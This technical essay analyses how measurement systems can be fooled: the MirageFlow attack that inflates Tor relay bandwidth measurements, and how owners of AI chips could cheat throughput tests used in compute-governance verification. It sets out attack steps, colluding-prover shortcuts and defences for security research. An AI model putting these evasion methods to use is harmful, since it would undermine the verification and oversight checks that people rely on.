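Sendner and colleagues turned this error into a deliberate attack, MirageFlow, which they first called TorMult in July 2023. In one variant, C-MirageFlow, all the relays run on one machine. A firewall filter detects the bandwidth authorities' addresses and drops all the relays' user traffic while any relay is being tested. In the other variant, D-MirageFlow, the relays run on cheap, slow servers behind a router that the attacker controls. The router sends test traffic to one fast server and leaves user traffic on the slow ones, so the relays can keep serving users during a test.

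Tor's Research Safety Board refused permission to try the attack on the live network because it might disrupt users, so the researchers built a private Tor network from virtual machines on one computer. The network had three directory authorities, five exit relays, two clients and an sbws scanner.

To test C-MirageFlow, the researchers limited the attacker's machine to 50 MB/s. A lone relay that dropped its user traffic was measured at about 25 MB/s. With five relays on the machine, each was measured at between 31 and 35 MB/s. Their total was 168 MB/s, which is 3.4 times the machine's limit and 6.8 times the lone relay's result. The exact inflation factor is uncertain because the measurements were noisy. The first relay's own result rose from 25 to 31 MB/s as the others joined, which the researchers attributed to some unlucky early measurements. Two of the other relays slowed as more joined,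 but by less than 5%. If the five relays had shared the machine's 50 MB/s equally, each would have been measured at 10 MB/s at most.

The D-MirageFlow experiment ran six relays on each of three servers limited to 25 MB/s, and sent the tests to a fourth server limited to 50 MB/s. Each of the 18 relays was measured at about 11 MB/s, for a total of 204 MB/s. (The paper's text mentions 16 relays, but its chart shows 18, whose results add up to the stated total.) This total is about four times the fast server's limit but only 1.6 times the combined 125 MB/s limit of all four servers. The virtual router and its encrypted tunnels slowed every test. The total grew in proportion to the number of relays, so an attacker could raise the 1.6 ratio by putting more relays on each slow server.

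### How often tests overlap

The attack weakens when two relays on the same machine are tested at once, which rarely happens with five relays and one scanner. To estimate the effect on the real network, Sendner and colleagues used Tor's published measurement files for May to July 2022. The files record only when each test ended, so the researchers assumed each test began 39 seconds earlier, their estimate of the median duration. They then picked random groups of relays from Artikel10, a real family of 120 relays, and looked for tests that overlapped, even briefly. A relay tested alone added 1 to the inflation factor, and two relays tested together added 0.5 each.

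A short formula gives nearly the same answers. Suppose five authorities each test every relay once a day at a random time. Two 39-second tests overlap if they start within 39 seconds of each other, in either order, which makes a window of 78 seconds. During a test of one relay in a group of *n*, the average number of overlapping tests of the others is

λ = (*n* − 1) × 5 × 78 ÷ 86,400,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If overlapping tests share the link equally, the expected inflation factor is

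*n* × (1 − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ.

| Relays on one machine | Factor from Tor's records (Sendner and colleagues) | Factor from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.91 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 19.16 | 19.2 |
| 30 | 28.03 | 28.1 |
| 120 | 92.52 | 92.8 |

The close match suggests that the result depends almost entirely on the number and length of the tests. More scanners would not help much, since even with seven authorities, as in December 2026, the formula gives a factor of about 84 for 120 relays.

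The paper puts three-way overlaps at 0.15% for 120 relays, which is probably a mistake. It also reports that 59% of tests ran alone and 28% overlapped with one other, which leaves 13% for larger overlaps. The factor of 92.52 is consistent with that 13%.

### Half of Tor's traffic from ten servers

Sendner and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would need to attract half of Tor's traffic. Relays advertised about 678 Gbit/s on average in 2022, so the attacker would have to add the same amount again. Ten servers with 100 MB/s each have a real capacity of 8 Gbit/s. With 109 relays on each server, an inflation factor of about 85 turns this into

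8 × 85 ≈ 680 Gbit/s.

No experiment tested this figure, which is extrapolated from a curve fitted to the overlap analysis. It assumes that a relay's share of traffic follows its measured bandwidth. Under Tor's actual formula, each relay would also have to report the whole link's speed as its own, which an attacker can easily do.

The ten servers could attract half of Tor's circuits but couldn't carry half its traffic. User traffic was 300 Gbit/s according to the researchers' conference slides, and half of that is about 19 times what the servers can handle. Most of those users' connections would stall, and 1,090 new relays would stand out in a network of about 7,000. An attacker who only wants to match the two ends of a connection needs little data from each user, but would still have to go unnoticed long enough to benefit.

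The paper also states that MirageFlow multiplies the 177-fold inflation of the earlier attack on TorFlow by the number of relays. But the inflation is relative to the traffic carried, so it stays at 177-fold if ten relays have ten times the weight and carry ten times the traffic. It would rise tenfold only if all ten together carried as little user traffic as one did before. The attacker does save the cost of nine more links.

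### The dispute over FlashFlow

Traudt and colleagues concede that FlashFlow would probably test relays on one machine at different times and credit each with the machine's full capacity. They note that TorFlow has the same problem. They propose testing pairs of relays simultaneously if the relays belong to a declared family or Tor suspects that one operator runs both. If two relays slow each other down, they share capacity. The authority would then link such pairs into groups and divide each group's measured capacity among its members. Proposal 316 suggests simultaneous tests at least for relays with the same network address, and perhaps for whole families or blocks of neighbouring addresses, but leaves the choice for later.

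Sendner and colleagues think FlashFlow would make the attack easier, because its tests are openly marked and relays can refuse them. They conclude that an attacker can schedule its relays' tests for different times.

The specification supports only part of that claim. The authority picks the time slots, and a relay cannot request a different one, but its operator can have it refuse any test.

An attacker would hardly need the veto against random scheduling, because ten relays assigned at random to one authority's 1,440 daily slots all land in different slots about 97% of the time. The veto matters if the authority deliberately tests the ten together. The attacker can then let one relay accept on Monday, another on Tuesday, and so on, while the rest refuse. Because the authority keeps each estimate for a week, seven relays could each have a current estimate of the machine's full capacity.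 The authority could prevent this by counting a refusal in a joint test as zero, but an honest relay with a temporary problem would then lose its weight.

Testing in pairs also misses some shared links. In a lab test by Traudt and colleagues, one Tor relay could forward at most 1.25 Gbit/s, because the program had used up a processor core. Suppose an operator runs 20 such relays on a machine with a 10 Gbit/s connection. Any two need only 2.5 Gbit/s, so every pair passes at full speed. Testing all 20 at once would require 25 Gbit/s, so each would get only 0.5 Gbit/s.

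Testing a whole family of relays at once would require far more bandwidth than FlashFlow was designed to use. Artikel10's 120 relays advertised about 16.6 Gbit/s in total. FlashFlow supplies 2.95 times the expected capacity, so the test would need about 49 Gbit/s of traffic, while the simulated team had 3 Gbit/s. Several authorities would have to coordinate to pool their measurers, and a reviewer of the FlashFlow plan objected to that in *Proposal XXX*. The reviewer argued that the authorities should generally stay independent, and that communication between them would add complexity and another way to fail.

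Sendner and colleagues suggest a less demanding check that uses today's scanners. If two relays share a machine, their results should drop whenever their tests overlap. The authorities could look for such drops in past records, but they would first need to start recording when each test begins. They could then confirm a suspicion by testing the suspected relays at the same time, since each authority already runs at least four tests in parallel.

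Before running a simultaneous test, someone has to suspect the right relays. Sendner and colleagues added five invented relays to Tor's records for May 2023, giving each a different name, address, contact and software version. Sybilhunter, a tool that searches for relays with a hidden common operator, did not find them.

### Tor's limit on relays per address

Tor's main defence has been to limit how many relays can share a network address. *No more than one server per IP address* (Bauer and McCoy, 2007) proposed limiting each address to three relays and a combined bandwidth of 8 MB/s. Tor adopted a relay limit, later set at two, but according to a note in the proposal, it never applied the bandwidth cap. The cap would have addressed shared capacity more directly, because it limits the total bandwidth credited to an address however many relays share it.

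Honest operators have good reason to run many relays on one machine. The original Tor program runs mostly on a single processor core, so a server with 64 cores needs dozens of relays to use them all. In the Tor Project's *Increase the amount of allowed relays per IP address to 8*, three groups of operators, including Artikel10, asked for up to 32 relays per address. They argued that the limit hindered only poorly organised attackers, while the price of an address had risen from about €6 in 2013 to €50–55.

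Tor raised the limit to four relays per IP address in early 2023. An investigation found that increase beneficial overall, and in June Koppen (2023) announced an increase to eight in *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*. Koppen called it a stopgap until relays based on Arti, Tor's newer software, can use several cores.

The change also makes MirageFlow cheaper. At two relays per address, the ten servers in the estimate above would need 550 addresses, costing at least €27,500 at the operators' prices. At eight per address, they need 140, costing about €7,000. However, relays that share an address are easier to identify as candidates for a joint test.

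Sendner and colleagues reported the attack through Tor's bug bounty programme. They also found several German families whose relays had matching addresses, uptimes and test results, the largest with 178 relays. They could not tell whether any of these families was cheating, and ordinary operators with large servers would produce the same matches.

### An oversubscribed switch between chips

In a cluster of AI chips, the shared resource is usually a layer of switches. Many clusters are oversubscribed, meaning the chips can together send more data than the upper switches can carry. This saves money, and many programs never fill the network. If a verifier tests the chips one pair at a time, every pair can still run at the full advertised rate.

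*Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (Tarraga-Moreno, Barley and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example, NVIDIA's DGX GH200, which connects up to 256 chips in groups of eight. Each chip can send 3.6 Tbit/s to the switches in its own group, so all eight together can send 28.8 Tbit/s. The links from each group to the upper switches carry only 14.4 Tbit/s. Four chips can therefore send data out of the group at full speed at the same time, but if all eight send at once, each gets 1.8 Tbit/s.

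The researchers simulated this network with every chip sending to random destinations, and it reached its limit at about 50% of the chips' maximum rate. The link counts predict nearly the same. Of the 255 possible destinations for each chip, 248 lie outside its group, so the upper links fill up at

0.5 ÷ (248 ÷ 255) ≈ 51%.

A customer who rents half of the chips in each group cannot discover this alone. The customer's chips can all run at full speed at the same time while the other half are idle, then slow down once other customers start work.

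### Eight chips in seven rounds

To load the shared switches, a verifier has to test many pairs of chips at once. No chip should be in two pairs at the same time, or its own port could limit the result. Eight chips form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, and a round-robin schedule covers them all in seven rounds of four pairs.

Suppose chips 1 to 4 share one switch and chips 5 to 8 share another. A full-capacity connection between the switches could carry the traffic of four pairs of chips in both directions, but the owner has installed half that capacity, enough for two pairs.

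| Round | Pairs | Pairs that cross between switches | Rate of crossing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8, 2–7, 3–6, 4–5 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 2–8, 1–3, 4–7, 5–6 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3–8, 2–4, 1–5, 6–7 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 4–8, 3–5, 2–6, 1–7 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 5–8, 4–6, 3–7, 1–2 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 | 6–8, 5–7, 1–4, 2–3 | 0 | – |
| 7 | 7–8, 1–6, 2–5, 3–4 | 2 | 100% |

With a full-capacity connection, every pair would run at 100% in every round. With half the capacity, eight of the 28 pairs would fall to 50%, but the average over all pairs would still be 86%, so the verifier should judge the cluster by its slowest round. If all traffic instead passed through a single switch at half capacity, every pair would fall to 50% in every round.

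The slow pairs also show where the bottleneck is. They form a ring, 1–8–4–5–3–6–2–7–1, and each step goes from one switch to the other. Every second chip in the ring is therefore on the same switch, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one and 5, 6, 7 and 8 on the other.

### A 72-chip rack

A rack of 72 chips has 2,556 pairs, which can be tested in 71 rounds of 36 simultaneous tests. At ten seconds per round, this takes about 12 minutes. Testing the pairs one at a time would take more than seven hours and would not load the shared switches.

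Suppose the rack consists of two groups of 36 chips, and the connection between them can carry 18 pairs at full speed instead of 36. Across the whole timetable, 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs cross between the groups, an average of 18.25 per round, so at least one round must overload the connection. The number of crossing pairs in a round is always even, because the remaining chips in each group pair off among themselves, so that round has at least 20. But if it has exactly 20, each crossing pair still gets 18 ÷ 20 = 90% of the full rate, and the owner could blame the missing 10% on ordinary overhead.

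A test across the two halves gives a much clearer result. The verifier pairs every chip in one half with a chip in the other, and all 36 pairs send data between the halves at once. The table shows the expected rates for two hypothetical fabrics if each chip can send 12 Tbit/s.

| Test | Pairs crossing at once | Full-capacity fabric (Tbit/s per chip) | Half-capacity fabric (Tbit/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
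| One pair at a time | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Round with 18 crossing pairs | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Round with 20 crossing pairs | 20 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Across the two halves | 36 | 12 | 6 |

In the last test, the full-capacity fabric carries 432 Tbit/s in each direction and the half-capacity one carries 216. The test takes a single round, but the verifier must know which chips belong to which group. There are about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to divide 72 chips into equal halves, and a badly chosen division can miss the bottleneck. In the DGX GH200, for example, a division that split every group of eight evenly would let each chip exchange data at full speed with a neighbour in its own group.

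Random pairings work well when the groups are small. In the DGX GH200, about 97% of pairs would link different groups and run at roughly half speed. With two groups of 36, only about half of the pairs would link different groups, and the half-capacity connection between the groups could carry nearly all of their traffic. The verifier would then need the wiring plan, or would have to run the full timetable and work out the groups from the slowest pairs.

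The deadline also has to be tight, because a half-capacity fabric passes every test in the table if the verifier allows twice the time that a full-capacity one needs. The owner could run half of the pairs first and the other half afterwards, each at full speed. The verifier also needs to tie each answer to a particular chip, or a few chips could answer for the whole rack.

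## When the prover controls both ends: what a challenge must contain

Testing many pairs of chips at once exposes a shared bottleneck only if the test data crosses the switches. When one company owns every chip, the receiving chip may be able to answer correctly without receiving the data. A challenge must therefore give the two chips no easier way to find the answer than sending the data.

### Two shortcuts for colluding chips

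Suppose a verifier tells chip A to send a terabyte to chip B, then asks B for a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. If A generated the data from a seed that both chips share, B can compute the hash itself. If the data is truly random, A can compute the hash and send B only the hash, typically 32 bytes. Even a very slow connection can carry a seed or a hash.

A verifier cannot confirm that chip A sent chip B all the data by asking B for a random sample. If the verifier asks for a thousand blocks out of a billion, B can wait for the request and fetch only those blocks from A. FlashFlow can check just a few of its random cells because the relay has to send all of them back to the measurers anyway.

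In *Making Peer-Assisted Content Distribution Robust to Collusion Using Bandwidth Puzzles*, Reiter, Sekar and colleagues studied the same problem in networks whose users pass files to each other and earn credit for uploads. Two colluding users can both confirm a transfer that never happened, much as colluding Tor relays can report invented traffic. The researchers add that the content must be hard to compress, since the users could otherwise exchange a small compressed version and claim credit for the original.

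### Estimating speed from two packets

Some internet tools avoid large transfers by estimating a link's speed from the gap between two packets. In this packet-pair technique, the verifier sends two packets of equal size back to back. The slowest link on the path spreads them out, so that

gap = packet size ÷ link speed.

The prover replies to each packet, and the verifier measures the gap between the replies. For 1,500-byte packets, the gap is 120 microseconds at 100 Mbit/s and 1,200 microseconds at 10 Mbit/s.

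*On the Security of Bottleneck Bandwidth Estimation Techniques* (Karame, Gubler and Čapkun, 2009) showed that a prover can choose the gap between its two replies. It can make a 100 Mbit/s connection look like 10 Mbit/s by delaying the second reply by 1,080 microseconds. It can exaggerate its download speed by waiting for both packets and then sending its replies close together. In tests over 10 and 100 Mbit/s connections, the false measurements looked almost the same as honest ones.

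Upload speeds are harder to exaggerate because the prover sends the large packets itself. They queue at its slow link, so they can't reach the verifier closer together than that link allows. But a prover can give its credentials to other machines it controls and claim the speed of the fastest one.

Karame and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from the measurements. Many traffic shapers, programs that limit a computer's data rate, released packets only when the system clock ticked. With 250 ticks per second and 1,500-byte packets, a shaper could imitate 3, 1.5 or 1 Mbit/s but nothing in between. A check for such values identified 76% of the provers that used shapers in a test on 200 computers. Some versions of Linux already had shapers that don't depend on the clock tick, and the check would miss those.

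Between AI chips, the technique would be even less useful. At NVLink's 12 Tbit/s, the gap between two 1,500-byte packets is one nanosecond, and the prover's own chips would report it. As a full remedy, Karame and colleagues propose a trusted router next to the prover that times the packets and signs the result. If no such router is available, they suggest transferring a whole block of data, because the measured rate then can't exceed what the link can carry.

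### Counting bits that the receiver could not know

A block transfer gives a reliable lower bound between colluding chips only if the receiver has no other source for the data. If chip B must deliver *N* bits that it could not have known beforehand, and does so within *T* seconds, then B received data at an average rate of about

*N* ÷ *T*.

A counting argument shows why. Suppose the verifier gives chip A *N* random bits and B receives only *m* bits from A. B can receive at most 2^*m* different messages of that length, so it can produce at most 2^*m* different answers. There are 2^*N* equally likely correct answers, which means

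chance of a correct answer ≤ 2^*m* ÷ 2^*N* = 2^−(*N* − *m*).

Leaving out 20 bits reduces B's chance of success to about one in a million, and leaving out a meaningful part of a terabyte reduces it to practically zero.

The verifier has to start the clock when it releases the first random bit and stop it when the last bit of the answer arrives. In the earlier example of loading 12 Tbit through an 800 Gbit/s port, this takes at least 15 seconds, so the test can establish a rate of only 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 Tbit/s, the speed of the verifier's port. The verifier can start the clock later only if the chips have nowhere to store the data they exchange before then.

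### A long stream from a short seed

The easiest way to supply data at NVLink speed is to give chip A a short seed and let it generate the rest. The verifier then needs almost no bandwidth, but chip B, if given the seed, can generate the same stream itself instead of receiving it from A.

A rough calculation suggests that B could generate the stream faster than the link could deliver it. Philox, a random-number generator that NVIDIA supplies for its GPUs, needs roughly 80 integer operations for every 16 bytes, or 5 per byte. An H100 GPU can receive 450 GB/s over NVLink, so matching the link takes about 2.3 trillion operations per second. The chip can perform roughly 15 trillion, enough to generate the stream about six times as fast as it could receive it. Matching the 1.5 TB/s of a Rubin GPU's NVLink would take 7.5 trillion operations per second, which the older H100 could also manage.

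Choosing a generator too slow for B to produce the data in time would not help the verifier, because A could not produce it in time either. A would have to prepare the data in advance, and B could do the same with a copy of the seed.

### Fresh random data at full speed

If the verifier instead feeds fresh random data into A for the whole test and B returns all of it, the *N* ÷ *T* argument applies directly, but the test needs a lot of data. The table shows how much a 30-second test needs in each direction. The first two rates are examples from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which proposes network switches that allow either very slow or normal communication with a pod of chips.

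| Link | Rate in one direction | Data for 30 seconds | 800 Gbit/s ports to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted link to a pod | 1 Mbit/s | 3.75 MB | 1 |
| Normal link to a pod | 400 Gbit/s | 1.5 TB | 1 |
| Network connection of one Rubin GPU | 1.8 Tbit/s | 6.75 TB | 3 |
| NVLink of one Rubin GPU | 12 Tbit/s | 45 TB | 15 |

The test is practical for a 400 Gbit/s link. The verifier needs one fast port at each end and a way to generate and check 50 GB of random data per second. The verifier doesn't have to store the 1.5 TB if it uses a keyed generator, as Mathewson suggested for FlashFlow, and keeps the key secret from the prover.

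To test NVLink, the verifier would have to supply and collect the data over NVLink itself, which means installing its own trusted chips in the prover's rack. Extra ports on the verifier's side are not enough, because a Rubin GPU can take in at most 1.8 Tbit/s from the network, 15% of what its NVLink can carry, and chip B has the same limit when it returns the data. B could not send back a hash to save bandwidth, because A could compute the hash and pass it to B.

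### A late question about two full memories

The verifier could avoid the high-speed feed by loading the data slowly and asking about it later. The design below illustrates the idea, but it is not deployed and lacks a full security proof.

The verifier fills 280 GB of each Rubin GPU's 288 GB memory with random data, different for each chip, which takes just under four minutes at 10 Gbit/s per chip. The verifier then reveals a permutation, a new order for chip B's bits, and asks for the inner product of chip A's bits and the reordered bits. The chips multiply each of A's bits by the bit of B's in the same position, add the products, and report 1 if the total is odd or 0 if it is even.

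Suppose A holds 1011 and B holds 1100. In the original order, the products are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the answer is 1. If the permutation reorders B's data to 0011, the products are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the answer is 0. The chips cannot prepare the answer in advance because they don't know the order.

The answer is a single bit, yet finding it takes a large transfer. Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich proved a classic result of this kind in the 1980s, in the field of communication complexity, which studies how much two parties must tell each other to compute something together. Suppose each chip holds *n* random bits that the other does not know. If the chips exchange *c* bits in total, counting both directions and the answer, then

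chance of a correct answer ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × 2^(−(*n* − *c*)/2).

If the two ends exchange 100 bits fewer than *n*, their advantage over a coin flip is at most 1 in 2⁵¹. This is because a conversation of *c* bits can distinguish at most 2^*c* groups of possible data. When there are too few groups, each one is large and contains almost equal numbers of cases with the answers 0 and 1.

The owner can weaken this bound by moving data between the chips while the verifier is loading it. Suppose each chip ends up with half of A's original data and half of B's. About half the pairs formed by a random permutation then have both bits on the same chip, which can multiply them without using the link, so the chips need to exchange only about *n* ÷ 2 bits. No other division of the original bits reduces the exchange further, so the verifier can take *n* ÷ 2 as *N* and let honest owners use the same arrangement.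 But an owner could also store combinations of bits instead of the bits themselves, and a full proof would have to rule out any gain from that.

With 280 GB on each chip, *n* is 2.24 Tbit and *N* is 1.12 Tbit. NVLink can carry 24 Tbit/s over both directions together, so the exchange takes at least 47 milliseconds. A correct answer within 50 milliseconds would show a combined rate of about

1.12 ÷ 0.05 = 22.4 Tbit/s.

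A chip with no link still has a 50% chance of guessing one answer correctly, so the verifier can repeat the question with new permutations, without reloading the data. The chance of guessing 20 answers in a row correctly is about one in a million, and 600 questions would extend the test to 30 seconds. A link that is somewhat too slow is no better than guessing, because the chips need nearly all of the *N* bits before the deadline.

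This assumes that neither chip has spare memory nearby. The 8 GB left free on each GPU would lower *N* by about 6%, since the chips could keep copies of some of each other's data. Another 280 GB next to either chip would lower *N* to zero, because that chip could keep a copy of everything. Many servers have that much main memory, but an H100 GPU can read it at only about 64 GB/s over PCIe, compared with 450 GB/s over NVLink, so the copy would help little. Some newer systems connect the main processor to the GPU with a version of NVLink, which would make this loophole much more serious.

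The design also assumes that computing takes little time compared with the transfer. A GPU can read its own memory roughly ten times as fast as NVLink delivers data, but only when it reads in sizeable pieces. Collecting trillions of single bits in random order would take far longer than the transfer, so the verifier would have to permute whole blocks. With 4 KB blocks, each chip holds about 68 million of them. An owner who precomputed the result for every possible pair of blocks would need about 580 TB to store the results. Any extra time the verifier allows for computing lowers the rate it can certify. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds instead of 50, a correct answer shows only 11.2 Tbit/s.

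### Bandwidth puzzles

Reiter and colleagues prevent the short-answer shortcut by making the answer slow to compute. In their bandwidth puzzle, the verifier and the users can generate the same *L* lists of *k* random positions in a file. The verifier secretly picks one list, reads the bits at those positions and sends out their hash. To find the right list, a user has to hash the bits from about half of the lists on average. With the researchers' settings, a puzzle for a 1 MB piece of video has about 6,900 lists of 30 positions.

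Everyone who claims to have the piece gets a different puzzle at the same moment and has to answer before a deadline. If the deadline is tight, a user who has the piece can solve one puzzle in time but not several more for friends, so the friends need enough of the piece to solve their own. The method works best for live video, because with older video, users who left the network with a copy could help solve the puzzles.

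In simulations with 100 honest users and 10 attackers, each with 19 fake identities, the puzzles kept video quality close to its level without an attack, while the attackers' quality fell by more than half. However, a fake identity's chance of solving its puzzle was assumed to be 10%, so the simulations tested how the puzzles affect the network, not how hard they are to cheat.

The deadline also has to allow for slow computers. In the researchers' tests, the fastest type of machine could solve about seven puzzles in the time the slowest type they accommodated needed for one, which gives an inflation factor of 7.

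Reiter and colleagues proved a limit on how many puzzles a group of colluders can solve. By that calculation, a puzzle for every 520 KB would expose half of a group of five on average, and a puzzle for every 4 MB would expose half of a group of 50. The limit becomes much weaker as the group grows. Zhang (2011), in *A New Bound on the Performance of the Bandwidth Puzzle*, proved a stronger result under which the required download grows in proportion to the size of the group. If the colluders solve all their puzzles, they must download on average about

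*n* × *P* × (*L* + 1) ÷ (2 × *q*) bits,

where *n* is the size of the content in bits, *P* is the total number of puzzles and *q* is the number of lists that one colluder can try before the deadline. The puzzles take *P* × (*L* + 1) ÷ 2 tries on average, so dividing by *q* gives the number of colluders who need the content. Zhang also describes a simple strategy that nearly achieves this minimum, so the formula cannot be improved by much.

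In Zhang's numerical example, each colluder has time to try twice as many lists as its own puzzles contain. Only a quarter of the colluders then need the content, which gives an inflation factor of 4. With only two chips, this setting would fail, because chip A could always solve both chips' puzzles and chip B would need no data.

A verifier could set a tighter deadline by giving each chip many small puzzles, because their total solving time varies less. With 100 puzzles, an honest chip would need about 50 × *L* tries on average and would almost always finish within 60 × *L*. Chip A would need about 100 × *L* tries to solve both sets, so it would almost certainly miss a deadline of 60 × *L*.

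Even so, the puzzle works poorly for chip links, because the owner of a data center can put more chips next to A, give them the content and have them solve B's puzzles. A verifier would therefore need to know how much computing power A can easily access.

The puzzle is also designed to show that data moved, with little regard to speed. Zhang suggests content of about 10 million bits and a deadline of several seconds. With a three-second deadline, *N* ÷ *T* is only about 3.3 Mbit/s. Showing 12 Tbit/s in three seconds would require 4.5 TB of content, about 16 times a Rubin GPU's memory.

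*CAPnet* (2019) describes a later puzzle for content networks that pay caches for delivering files. A client and a dishonest cache may claim a delivery that never happened. The puzzle lets the publisher choose how much of the file's bandwidth the pair must use on average, for example 95%. A puzzle that requires a higher share takes more work to create and solve.

### Relying on honest third parties

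Other protocols limit collusion by involving people whom the prover does not control. *Proof of Backhaul* (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes one for checking the internet connections of wireless access points whose hosts are paid for providing them. It combines several senders, called challengers, so that none of them needs a connection as fast as the one under test.

Each of *n* challengers sends *k* packets made of digital signatures, timed so that they all reach the access point's connection together. Only the holder of a challenger's secret key can produce its signatures, so the prover cannot make the packets itself. Up to *f* challengers may be dishonest and send nothing, so the prover waits for (*n* − *f*) × *k* packets and then returns a hash of what it received. The challengers time the exchange, and the verifier uses the median time.

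Dishonest challengers can also help the prover. In what Sheng and colleagues call a rushing attack, they deliver their packets over a separate fast route. In an information sharing attack, they give the prover their secret keys so that it can make the packets itself, which is the same shortcut as giving chip B a seed. Either way, up to *f* × *k* packets may never cross the connection. The protocol therefore reports only

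measured speed × (*n* − 2*f*) ÷ (*n* − *f*).

The table shows results with ten challengers in tests lasting about 100 milliseconds. The last column gives three quarters of the measured speed, to allow for two dishonest challengers.

| Real speed (Mbit/s) | What two challengers did | Measured (Mbit/s) | Guaranteed (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Behaved honestly | 246 | 184 |
| 250 | Used a separate fast route | 331 | 249 |
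| 250 | Sent nothing | 241 | 181 |
| 1,000 | Behaved honestly | 921 | 691 |

The correction worked as intended, since the rushing attack raised the guaranteed speed only to just under the real speed. However, it also credits an honest prover with about a quarter less than its measured speed. The security proof requires fewer than a third of the challengers to be dishonest. If half were dishonest, the correction factor would be zero. When chip A is the only sender and belongs to the prover, every challenger is in effect dishonest. Independent challengers could test how fast chip B receives data from them, but not how fast it receives data from A.

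TorCoin, a proposed digital currency for paying Tor relays, also depends on honest participants. The client and three relays in a circuit measure how much data they pass from end to end, and together earn coins in proportion to that amount. If participants could choose their partners, four colluders could form a circuit and report traffic they never carried. A companion protocol, TorPath, is meant to prevent this by assigning participants to circuits at random. Rob Jansen, one of TorCoin's designers, surveys such payment schemes in the Tor Project's *Tor incentives research roundup*.

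If an attacker controls a fraction *a* of the clients and the same fraction of the relays, the chance that a random circuit consists entirely of its machines is about *a*⁴. That is 1 in 10,000 if the attacker controls 10% of each, and 1 in 16 if it controls half. When two chips have the same owner, *a* is 1, so random assignment gives no protection. The designers published the scheme in 2014 without a working implementation.

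### No published protocol for accelerators

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published protocol for testing throughput between two accelerators that belong to the same prover. AI governance proposals mostly involve enforcing a cluster's layout instead. O'Gara and colleagues suggest chips that communicate at high speed only within a predefined pod, or an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect or on their total bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers protected areas inside chips that could confirm facts about a computation. Such hardware might also sign its own traffic counts.

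*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) is probably the closest work in subject. It examines what timing and memory measurements can reveal about GPUs, and it cites research on puzzles that take a minimum time to solve and on secret communication over the links between GPUs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. The design is meant to stop an owner from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work, so it covers the cluster's outer connections and does not measure speed.

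A similar splitter on the link between two chips would make a speed test much simpler, because the verifier could count the bits on the fibre directly. It would not matter whether the chips had generated those bits from a shared seed. But the NVLink connections inside current racks run over copper, so an optical splitter could not tap them.

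## What a throughput test cannot show: a direct wire, or the absence of a faster one

Suppose chip B answers a challenge in time, and could have done so only by receiving the verifier's random data from chip A. The verifier then knows how fast the data travelled, but not its route. The data may have crossed a single cable, passed through a switch or a third chip, or travelled over several slower connections at once. The owner may also have a faster connection that was not used during the test.

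### Which routes a measured rate rules out

A high rate rules out routes that are too slow to have carried the data. The verifier can compare the measured rate with the most that all the other routes could have carried between them:

rate over the claimed link ≥ measured rate − combined maximum of all other routes.

Data that doesn't reach an H100 GPU over NVLink, including data from a network card, has to come through the chip's PCIe connection. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a lab report by the engineering firm Amodo Design, gives the nominal rate of a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection as about 64 GB/s. *Backend Network Topologies for AI Fabrics* lists half that rate in each direction for an H100 server, which matches the older PCIe 4.0. The higher figure is safer here, because a verifier who underestimates how much data could arrive over PCIe will attribute too much of it to the claimed link. Real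 transfers run a little slower than nominal rates, so a route's nominal rate is an upper limit on what it could have contributed.

| Measured rate into an H100 (GB/s) | Most that PCIe could have carried | Least that NVLink must have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 430 | 64 | 366 |

A result of 50 GB/s is no evidence of NVLink, because a 400 Gbit/s network port can deliver that much. The two chips could be in the same server or in different buildings. A result of 430 GB/s shows that most of the data used NVLink.

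The comparison is harder in newer systems. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the AI verification company Lucid Computing, lists the GPU-to-CPU connection in NVIDIA's GB200 racks at 900 GB/s. If that figure counts both directions, the verifier has to subtract 450 GB/s, which is half of what the GPU's NVLink can carry one way.

A transfer rate that only NVLink can explain doesn't prove that two GPUs are directly wired together. In a server with eight H100 GPUs, the GPUs communicate through NVSwitch, NVIDIA's switch chip, according to a VMware guide. The guide lists the total bandwidth as up to 7.2 TB/s, eight times one GPU's 900 GB/s. A switch with that much capacity doesn't slow any pair down, so a speed test can't detect it.

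A third chip that forwards the data can be equally hard to detect, since it can receive 450 GB/s from A while sending 450 GB/s to B. The verifier can expose it by testing all the chips at once, which leaves none of them with capacity to spare for forwarding. If each chip can send at a rate *C*, and data makes *h* hops from chip to chip on average, then

rate per chip ≤ *C* ÷ *h*.

If *C* is 450 GB/s and every chip achieves 430 GB/s, *h* is at most 1.05, so at most about 5% of the data can have gone through another tested chip on the way. Chips outside the test could still have forwarded some of the data.

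Response times can narrow the possibilities further, because a prover can delay a reply but can't make a signal cross a path faster than the hardware allows. One retimer, a chip that regenerates the signal in a copper link, adds about 60 nanoseconds, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. However, the prover's own chips would report the response times, and a nearer chip could answer in place of the one under test.

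Whether the data crossed a wire or a switch matters to an inspector, though it matters little to a customer who wants speed. The owner has to move a cable by hand but can reconfigure many switches with a command, and so could connect the same chips to different ones after the inspector leaves.

The inspector needs something other than a speed test to learn the wiring. Cluster management software already shows operators in detail how their chips connect, but O'Gara and colleagues consider it unclear whether such software could resist tampering. A server's main processor can detect only its own PCIe and network connections, and a switch can detect only the devices plugged into it, so neither can confirm the layout of a whole cluster.

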